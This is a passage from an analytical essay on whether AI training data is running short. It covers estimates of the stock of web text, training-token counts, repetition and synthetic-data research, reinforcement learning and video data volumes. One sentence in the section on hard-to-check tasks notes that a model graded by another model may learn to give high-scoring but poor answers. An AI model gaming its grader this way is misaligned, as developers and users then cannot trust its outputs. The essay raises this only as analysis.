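Later estimates differ mainly in how much filtering they assume. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* counted all 500 trillion tokens of the deduplicated indexed web as usable. That would support a training run of up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, a size Epoch expected runs to reach about five years later if compute grew fourfold a year. Epoch's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, puts the stock at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens and says developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027.

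The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives a much lower figure of about 10^13 tokens for high-quality text on the public internet, and describes models as already close to that limit. Epoch abandoned an estimate of the same size in 2024, and several developers had trained on two or three times as many tokens before the report came out. The figure may hold for books, papers and good journalism, but it cannot be the limit on useful training text.

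### How much text recent models have used

Companies that release their models' weights usually say how many tokens they trained on, but the makers of the leading closed models usually do not. The counts below are from Epoch AI's database. The last column shows the ratio D/N, which is approximately 6D²/C because C ≈ 6ND. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters that each token uses.

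| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 500 |
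| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 700 |

Not all of these tokens are distinct human writing. Llama 4's count includes images and video, and others may include repeated or machine-written text. The database also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this figure was probably inferred from Epoch's compute estimate for the model rather than counted. It is close to that estimate divided by six times the 5.1 billion parameters the model uses for each token.

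Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, using about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. If none of those tokens were repeats, they make up over a third of the distinct usable text on the web. Like Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 was trained on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch finds that training sets for language models have been growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold in the 2024 forecast. Growing 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion at about the end of 2026.

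### When compute outruns text

Training on D tokens at *r* tokens per parameter takes C = 6D²/r FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20, D = √(10C/3), so Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP corresponds to the 41 trillion tokens mentioned earlier. Epoch's 300 trillion tokens would support 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times as much as Grok 4 used. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it will reach that level in ln 54 / ln 5 ≈ 2.5 years, at the start of 2028, which agrees with Epoch's median.

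Text runs short sooner if developers train on more tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers might reasonably use five times the optimal number. According to Epoch's summary, up to a hundred times could be profitable, depending on how demand responds to quality.

Nearly all the models in the table above are mixtures of experts, which need more text than ordinary networks even when the developer wants only the best model for the training budget. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts the optimal number of tokens per parameter used at about three times that of an ordinary network when each token uses one-eighth of the parameters, and about six times when each token uses one in 32. The post adds that Meta measured an optimum of 40 tokens per parameter, not 20, when it planned Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per parameter used,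 but this is a rough guess because it combines results from different models and different data.

| Tokens per parameter used | Basis | Compute that 300 trillion tokens support (FLOP) | Date at fivefold growth | Compute that 100 trillion distinct tokens support (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 2.7 × 10^28 | Start of 2028 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 40 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4 × 10^28 | Mid-2027 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
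| 100 | Five times Chinchilla | 5.4 × 10^27 | Start of 2027 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 240 | Mixture of experts, 1 in 32 | 2.3 × 10^27 | Mid-2026 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 2,000 | A hundred times Chinchilla | 2.7 × 10^26 | Before Grok 4 | 3 × 10^25 |

The last column shows the most compute a training run can use without repeating data. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, this is only six times Grok 4's training compute. At 240 tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute as Grok 4 would need about 140 trillion tokens, more than the web's distinct usable text.

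The dates assume that the record kept rising after July 2025, but no later run larger than Grok 4's is known. If fivefold annual growth resumed only in December 2026, the date in the top row would move to mid-2029. If growth also slowed to 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, the date would move to early 2031. The compute totals for models such as Grok 4 also include training stages that use little human text, which pushes the dates back further.

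Models can keep improving after these dates because developers can still train larger ones on a fixed amount of text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger model reduces the penalty for having too few parameters but not the penalty for having too little data. The two penalties are of similar size in a compute-optimal run, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the avoidable loss. Epoch AI estimates that training larger models on 300 trillion tokens would bring gains equivalent to up to about another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, after which progress would level off. Such models are also expensive to run.

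### Where more text could come from

If training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling the stock of text delays the shortage by only about ten months. This is because the number of tokens needed grows as the square root of compute, so demand for text rises by a factor of 2.2 a year. Even if compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the shortage by just a year and a half.

**Private text.** Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (10^15) tokens. The platform figure is very rough. They counted about 100 trillion tokens on Facebook and divided by its 3.6% share of web traffic to get 3,000 trillion for all closed platforms. The same method gives 580 trillion when based on Instagram and 140 trillion when based on Reddit. Their messaging figure contains an error. They converted an average WhatsApp message of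 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but their own rate of 0.8 words per token gives 7. Correcting this raises the yearly flow from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion, which would not change the forecast much. They estimated that all this private text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

Rival companies own the platforms and people wrote the messages expecting privacy, so no developer is likely to get all of this text. Social media posts are also probably worse training material than web pages. A single owner could still gain a lot. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens, before any filtering, roughly match the total for all distinct, usable text on the web.

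**Other languages.** The 2024 estimate already includes web text in every language, but it could be too low if Google and Common Crawl favour English pages. About 45% of Common Crawl is in English, while one observatory of online languages estimates that only 20% of web content is. If the observatory is right, the true total is at most 2.25 times the estimate, and the shortage comes a year later.

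**Paid writing.** According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, technology companies were already looking for skilled writers and experts to produce training text in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 90 trillion tokens, so a year of this work might double the stock of distinct text and delay the shortage by ten months. The researchers thought it unlikely to be economical. The cost looks less extreme beside the nearly $1 trillion a year now spent on AI hardware and data centres, though the same money could buy many chips instead.

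### Losing access to text that exists

Copyright could shrink the stock far more than any of these sources could enlarge it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, assembled partly because lawsuits against AI companies could lead to damages in the billions. The collection has 8 terabytes of text, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each. Its compute ceiling is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/400 of the compute used to train Grok 4. *Common Corpus* (2025), which presents another such collection, lists earlier ones of 228 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens. If developers could use only text of this kind, they would have run short years ago.

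In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of authors' books by training language models on them. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. The judge in the Meta case indicated that better evidence of harm to the market for books could have changed the outcome.

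Even before these rulings, Epoch AI doubted that copyright would cut the volume of text much. It argued that individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a company had trained on their work or to pay for a lawsuit, and that large publishers could sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media had done with OpenAI. Epoch expected restrictions to affect books and news most, which are among the best sources. The argument about volume is reasonable, but it relies partly on writers being unable to enforce their rights, so a successful class action would weaken it.

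Some developers restrict the data they train on. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter mixture of experts, "exclusively on clean, enterprise-grade data", and that the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. A company can evidently be selective about its data and still train a strong model, though "enterprise-grade" does not necessarily mean licensed.

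Website owners can also block crawlers, and *Common Corpus* says web text is becoming harder to acquire and use. Blocking prevents new copies but doesn't remove text that developers have already archived. The indexed web grows by at most about 10% a year, so if every site blocked crawlers, developers would lose some 50 trillion raw tokens annually, of which 5 to 20 trillion would survive filtering. This would hurt newcomers without archives and leave every model without information about recent events, but it would barely change when text runs short.

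Machine-written text causes a similar problem because it makes new human writing harder to pick out. OpenAI's systems alone were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, although only some of that reaches public pages. In an Associated Press story republished by Fortune (2024), Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, worried about "garbage content" polluting the internet. A commenter on *Will we run out of ML data?* recalled an earlier case in machine translation, when crawlers collected web pages translated by Google as examples of human translation, and screening them out took a lot of work.

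It is unclear how much harm model-generated text has done so far. Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when models learn from other models' output. *Future of AI Models* (2025) finds measurable signs of it in current training data, but describes its own projection as preliminary and noisy. Most of the stock of text dates from before 2022 and is almost free of the problem.

### Whether text is the binding limit

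Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and later a co-founder of OpenAI, argued at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that training data is limited. He said that "we have but one internet" and compared the data to fossil fuel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also says that the main constraint is now text rather than compute.

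Transformer instead attributes the pause in record-size runs to a shortage of chips. Epoch's Josh You told the publication that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 graphics processors, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs 58 trillion tokens, which the web can supply without repeats. A shortage of chips is therefore the better explanation for the largest models of 2025. Smaller companies that train cheap models on tens of trillions of tokens could run short of text first.

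Chips now limit training runs less than they did. All of Colossus 2, running for about two months, could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which at 20 tokens per parameter would use up the 100 trillion distinct tokens. The thousandfold increase over Grok 4 would need 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times Epoch's effective stock, which already counts repeated passes. Villalobos and colleagues agree that human-written text cannot sustain growth on that scale, but they think developers will probably get past the shortage with synthetic text, other kinds of data and training methods that get more out of each token.

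## Spending more compute on language without new text

A developer who has used up the useful text can train on it again, have a model rewrite it, or give a model problems to solve and reward correct answers. These methods all use compute and need little new human writing. The better they work, the less reason a developer has to turn to video.

### Training on the same text again

Each token changes a network's parameters only slightly, so the network can still learn a good deal from a second pass over the same text. After enough passes, it starts to overfit. It memorises particular sentences, so its predictions of the training text keep improving while its loss on unseen text stops falling and then rises.

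To measure what repetition is worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They replaced the token count D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with an effective count, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

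| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes of new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Repeating the same text a few times barely lowers a model's quality. When a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when it made one pass over 178 billion. Code can also replace some of the text. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced half of an 84-billion-token training set with Python, the model did no worse on 19 language tasks.

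This formula overestimates how much repeating text helps. It predicts that 25 passes over the web's roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens would be worth 1,300 trillion new ones, enough for a thousandfold increase in training compute over Grok 4. But the loss it predicts can only level off, whereas real loss eventually rises, and the researchers left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted it.

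Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with more passes, a larger model or less text. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the predicted best model has 950 million parameters and is trained for seven passes under the 2023 formula, compared with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under theirs. They trained both, and their model's loss was about 0.09 lower.

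Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value more directly. For each model trained on repeated text, they worked out how much new text a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87–102% as much as new ones. Over eight passes, the average value of a repeated token fell to about 65% when the model saw 300 tokens per parameter in total, and to nothing when it saw only five. The average value drops to half after roughly this many passes:

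R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. Finishing all the passes over one portion of the text before starting the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out.

Chai and Xiong also predicted that the best way to spend growing compute on a fixed amount of text is to increase the model's size and the number of passes at the same time, until the loss stops improving. For 500 million distinct tokens, this happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, or 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about 35 times the compute ceiling of the text, and the same model could have reached the same result with a single pass over about three times as much text.

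If the same proportions held for 100 trillion tokens, repetition could use about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 200 times as much as Grok 4 took. The repeated text would be as useful as about 300 trillion tokens of new text, which matches Epoch AI's effective stock. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates to 200,000 times as much text as in the experiment. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives some reason to think it is too low, because in its mathematical analysis of much simpler models, the number of useful passes rises with the size of the dataset.

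### Training methods for scarce text

Developers can also reduce memorisation directly, usually with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step so that a pattern survives only if the data keep reinforcing it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this with just 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes through the text. With about 30 times as much weight decay, the larger model did better, and the ordinary method would have needed 2.1 times as much text to match it.

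Ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained separately from different random starts, gave a larger gain. The models pick up somewhat different features of the text, so their errors partly cancel. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

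Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues trained a single model to replace an ensemble of eight. They had the ensemble write text, then trained the single model, which was an eighth of the ensemble's size, on that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that averaging the predictions of several small language models delayed the point at which further passes over the same text did harm.

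The gains are real, but they take a very large amount of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 11,000 times the compute ceiling for 200 million tokens, whereas 3.75 times as much real text would raise the ceiling only 14-fold. Ensembles can therefore use almost any amount of compute, but each extra FLOP improves the results very little.

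The method looks more practical for specialised subjects, where text is already scarce. Kim and colleagues trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion distinct tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens.

Another approach is to change the training task. A diffusion language model learns by filling in words hidden at random throughout a passage, instead of predicting the next word. Each pass hides different words, so the model has new blanks to fill in the same text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python for the equivalent of about 150 passes, and it overtook an ordinary model trained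 under matched settings. That run used about 500 times the compute ceiling of its data.

Later work suggests that much of this advantage came from comparing diffusion models with poorly tuned ordinary ones. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, but the diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the ordinary model may not be better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces the benefit mainly to the random hiding of tokens, which can also be used to train ordinary models. When Xu and colleagues added a version of it to well-tuned ordinary models, the models improved about as much as they would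 have with 1.3 times as much text.

### Text that models write

The simplest synthetic text is a rewrite of something a person wrote. Training a model on several wordings of the same content makes memorising any one wording less useful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 164,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, up to 32 times each. They then trained a much smaller model on the originals and the rewrites together. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, about the same improvement as they would have got from using 1.48 times as much real text.

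The 32 rewrites contained about 18 times as many tokens as the originals, and the gain had levelled off by then. The team raised the gain to 1.80 times by cutting each document into pieces and having Llama write reasoning to link each piece to the next. Llama had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have passed to the smaller model. The researchers think the gains would mostly remain if a developer trained the rewriting model on the same text, but they lacked the resources to test this.

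These gains partly add to one another. Repeated passes make text go about three times as far, an ensemble 3.75 times and linked reasoning 1.8 times. Multiplying these gains would make 100 trillion tokens worth about 2,100 trillion, more than the 1,300 trillion needed. This estimate is generous because the baselines differ and the experiments used only hundreds of millions of tokens. An ensemble on the same proportions would need about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, more than 60 times the compute that the 1,300 trillion tokens were meant to match. Better use of text can therefore delay the shortage for years, but it probably can't support a thousandfold increase in compute at close to the usual return.

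Training on model output can also cause model collapse, in which more and more rare material disappears over several generations of models. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document in a million, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents cannot learn it.

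Keeping the original text in the training data prevents this loss of rare phrases, because the model can still learn them from it. In 2025, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the 200 million real tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model they had trained on the real text alone. The synthetic text held no new facts. The new model probably did better because it combined what it would have learned by itself with what the first model had learned, much as an ensemble does.

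A model that learns from its own wrong answers will also tend to repeat them. In mathematics and programming, developers can have a model write problems and solutions, then keep only those that pass a check. The check adds information the model did not have about which of its answers are right.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over 200 worked solutions with a single pass over much larger sets, using the same number of training steps. The 200 repeated solutions gave better results on competition mathematics and hard science questions. Fine-tuning of this kind therefore needs very little new text, but for the same reason it doesn't use much compute.

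### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning uses the check during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the version used for mathematics and code "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. The training software then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, and training produces most of its own data, as with AlphaGo Zero's games against itself.

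Training a model on its own attempts at problems takes a lot of compute for each word a person has written. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating and training on those attempts takes about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, even if the problem itself is only 100 tokens long.

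Even so, it would take about 4 billion such rounds to use as much compute as Grok 4's training. A developer with a million problems would have to go through them all 4,000 times. Long before that, the model would be solving most of them on every attempt, and a model learns little from comparing attempts that all succeed or all fail. To keep using more compute productively, developers need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time, or tasks that take much longer.

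The leading developers do not publish how they divided their training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in 2026. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best division in small models by varying the split while keeping total compute fixed. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. Reinforcement learning works poorly on a weak model, so when compute was limited it was better to spend nearly all of it on pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with more compute because further pretraining brought smaller gains. A model of that size is thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the increase in the share is more informative than the 32% figure.

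According to *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, against fourfold a year for standard training, and expected the two to converge by 2026. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a training budget, two tenfold increases bring it to the size of the whole budget, and after that it can grow only as fast as total compute.

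Models trained this way also use more compute when they answer, because they first write out long chains of reasoning in which they try approaches and correct mistakes. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, a 10,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A billion such answers a day would use 7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than Grok 4's training used. Answering uses the same chips as training, although this compute doesn't go into training a model.

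### How much faster models improved

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale, is the best broad measure of what all this achieved. Epoch AI's trend line through the models that set a record on release has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, the last model without reasoning to set a record, scored 138 almost two years later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

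The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning and other further training to the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 140. That 7-point gain is about a year's progress at the older rate.

Scores on the index also rose while the record for training compute appears not to have risen. Grok 4 scored 147, and a month later GPT-5 scored 150 with less than a sixth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The highest score then rose another 12 points by June 2026, which suggests that companies had found other productive uses for their chips.

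It is harder to say how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer at about the same time. Epoch also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the 14 points include any improvements in pretraining. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date instead and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The first reasoning model came out five months after that date, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

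You's expected slowdown hardly shows in the data Epoch used, which run to August 2026. By mid-August, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, while the trend pointed to a record of about 164. But the gap was within the normal scatter, and two months is too short to show that progress had slowed.

### What these methods still need

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, all three of which lean heavily on mathematics and programming. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for WeirdML, so it could have missed an acceleration. But code is easy to check, so the result suggests that gains from training on one kind of task may not carry over fully even to similar ones.

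Many useful tasks are hard to check. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a business plan was wise, which may not be clear for years. Developers can use another model to judge the answers, but the model being trained may then learn to give answers that score well without being good. For these tasks, developers may get more from further pretraining, which again depends on the supply of text.

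The checkable tasks also need their own data: problems with known answers, software with good tests, and simulated workplaces where a program can verify whether the model finished the job. People have to build, or at least check, much of this data. It amounts to far fewer words than pretraining uses, and models can help write it, but its supply could limit reinforcement learning just as the supply of text limits pretraining.

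The third premise of the argument for visual data is that other uses of compute on language are not enough. This premise is weak for now, because developers have found uses that improved their models quickly without a matching increase in human text. A company with spare chips in 2026 did not need video to make use of them. The premise could still become true around 2030 if developers run short of good problems while their compute keeps growing.

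## How much image, video and 3D data exists

Video is abundant for developers who run short of good uses for compute on language. At the end of 2025, YouTube held 29 billion videos totaling about 280,000 years of footage, according to the research firm Omdia, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). It is harder to say how much training that could supply, because people measure video in at least four ways and the answers can differ by a factor of hundreds.

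### Bytes, tokens and information

An hour of high-definition video has 86,400 frames of about two million pixels each. Each pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so the raw video is about 540 gigabytes. Hardly anyone stores raw video, and compression software instead keeps an occasional complete frame and records only what moved or changed in the frames between. Epoch AI puts the compressed size at about one gigabyte an hour, more than 500 times smaller.

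Compressed bytes are a better guide to content than raw bytes, but still a poor one. Footage of a tree in the wind takes up many bytes because the leaves move unpredictably, while a filmed chess game takes up few, however much a viewer might learn from it.

Models process video as tokens, and the developer chooses how many tokens represent each second of footage. The amount of information worth learning is a separate quantity, which nobody can determine from file size. The closest measure is epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues proposed as a measure of learnable structure, but it includes useless structure as well as useful structure.

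Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, used settings that make a convenient worked example. They shrank every frame to 224 × 224 pixels and took one frame a second. Cutting such a frame into squares 14 pixels wide gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The model can read those values directly, or a separate network that already recognises images can first turn them into a more abstract description. With one token per patch, an hour of video comes to

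256 tokens × 3,600 seconds = 921,600 tokens

Every setting in that sum is a choice:

- **Resolution.** A 4K frame, cut into patches of the same size without shrinking, gives about 42,000 tokens instead of 256. According to Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025), 35% of the video arriving on YouTube is in 4K.
- **Frame rate.** At 24 frames a second, the hour comes to 22 million tokens.
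- **Compression over time.** A patch can cover several frames as well as an area of the picture. Bill Peebles, who led the team behind OpenAI's video generator Sora, describes these "spacetime" patches in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* as little boxes with a width, a height and a duration. If each box spans four frames, video at 24 frames a second needs 1,536 tokens a second instead of 6,144.

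### A year of uploads

The usual figure for new video on YouTube is 500 hours a minute. Digiday repeated it in 2025, but Elite Content Marketer's *YouTube statistics* traces it to February 2023 and finds no revision since. YouTube now reports the number of new videos instead, which is more than 20 million a day. Both figures can be right only if the average new video lasts a little over two minutes. That seems slightly long, because Omdia finds that over 90% of uploads are Shorts, the site's short clips. If Shorts averaged 30 seconds and everything else ten minutes, the rate would be about 340 hours a minute. The old figure may be somewhat high, but it is the right order of magnitude.

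Five hundred hours of new video a minute adds up to 263 million hours a year. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, that is about 240 trillion tokens, more than twice the distinct usable text on the web and not far below Epoch's effective stock of 300 trillion. At 24 frames a second the total is 5,800 trillion, but most of the extra tokens amount to repeated data, because neighbouring frames are only a twenty-fourth of a second apart and, in a recorded lecture, almost identical.

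A developer would also throw out copies, near-static footage and junk. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023) provides the best evidence on what YouTube contains. The sample included slideshows of still photos, class lectures, recorded Zoom meetings and barely audible three-second clips of ceremonies. In a hand-sorted part of the sample, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games. Game footage shows simulated physics, which may not match real physics.

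Nobody knows how much of the data would remain after careful filtering. In its most generous scenario, Epoch AI discards 80% of all data, partly because FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, leaves out about 85% of its source text. The table applies the same 80% cut to video. Its first row uses Epoch's central guess that a second of video is worth 22 text tokens.

| Encoding | Tokens per second | One year's uploads (trillions) | The same after an 80% cut | All of YouTube after an 80% cut |
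|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's text-equivalent rate | 22 | 21 | 4 | 39 |
| 1 frame a second | 256 | 240 | 48 | 450 |
| 24 frames a second, patches spanning 4 frames | 1,536 | 1,450 | 290 | 2,700 |
| 24 frames a second, every frame separate | 6,144 | 5,800 | 1,160 | 11,000 |

A training run with a thousand times Grok 4's compute would need about 1,300 trillion tokens at the ratio of tokens to parameters that suits text. Filtered YouTube supplies a third of those tokens at one frame a second, and the same footage supplies eight times as many as needed at 24. Because the compute ceiling grows with the square of the token count, the ceilings in the table's top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 78,000. Video can certainly supply enough tokens for such a run, but the size of the archive doesn't determine how much of it would count as new data. That depends on how the video is encoded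 and what models can learn from it.

### Published estimates of the stock

Nobody outside Google can count YouTube's videos directly, but *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders estimate the number. Every video has an 11-character identifier, and there are quintillions of possible identifiers. A program tries random ones, measures the fraction that lead to real videos, and multiplies that fraction by the number of possible identifiers. Only about one in several hundred million is in use, so the program uses YouTube's search engine, which ignores capitalization and therefore checks many identifiers with each query.

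This method gave about 14 billion public videos in 2023. Epoch AI multiplied that by an average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds, or 273,000 years, and rounded up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet. Omdia later estimated twice as many videos but nearly the same total length. The growth of Shorts could explain much of that, though two more years of uploads at 500 hours a minute should have added about 60,000 years of video. The two estimates are close enough for this purpose.

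Epoch's extrapolation from YouTube to the whole internet is less certain. It argued that the total is probably not much greater than YouTube's because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic. But the other 93% includes traffic to other large video sites, so the total could be several times higher.

Epoch AI also estimated the number of images at about 10 trillion, based on a report that people take around a trillion photographs a year. Most of those photographs presumably stay on phones and in private accounts. LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections, lists 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. At 256 tokens each, they come to 1.5 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. Large companies hold more images, but a developer can collect far fewer than 10 trillion.

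Epoch AI estimated how many text tokens an image is equivalent to, based on how compactly software can encode it. Meta's Chameleon model used 1,024 tokens for an image of 512 × 512 pixels. Another encoder used 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 2^18 entries, so each could carry 18 bits. A typical text token carries 16, so Epoch counted the image as 256 × 18/16, or about 290 text tokens. A third encoder used 32 tokens of 11 bits each, equivalent to 22 text tokens. Epoch took 22 as its central guess for an image or a second of video, with a full range of 2 to 290, which it calls "an extremely rough guess".

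The stock of 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second, comes to about 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch rounds to 400 trillion. Epoch puts raw web text at 500 trillion. It says adding the visual data to the text would allow training runs ten times larger, but by its own figures the increase would be only about threefold. Going from 500 to 900 trillion tokens multiplies the data by 1.8 and the ceiling on training compute by 1.8², or 3.2. A tenfold increase would require about three times the data, with images and video each matching the text.

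Epoch's range for all kinds of data together is far wider, from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030. The upper end assumes 100 tokens per image or second of video, twice as many images and seconds of video, a doubling of the stock by 2030, and ten passes over the data left after filtering.

Peebles reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He told Sequoia Capital that the "intelligence per bit of video is much lower" than that of text, but that the total across all video is higher, and he found it hard to imagine ever fully running out. Using Epoch's figure of 22 text tokens a second, each of the 256 visual tokens in the worked example is worth about a twelfth of a text token. Peebles ran a team that sells generated video, but the counts support his claim about supply. He also suspected that adding video would keep bringing gains for a very long time, which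 can't be tested with the counts.

Video also contains speech, which can be transcribed into text. If someone talked at 150 words a minute through all 280,000 years of YouTube, the transcripts would hold about 28 trillion tokens. The true figure must be much lower because a lot of the footage is music or has no speech. Transcripts could be a useful supplement to the web's 100 trillion distinct tokens, but a developer who wanted only the transcripts would have no reason to train on the images.

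### The much smaller supply of 3D data

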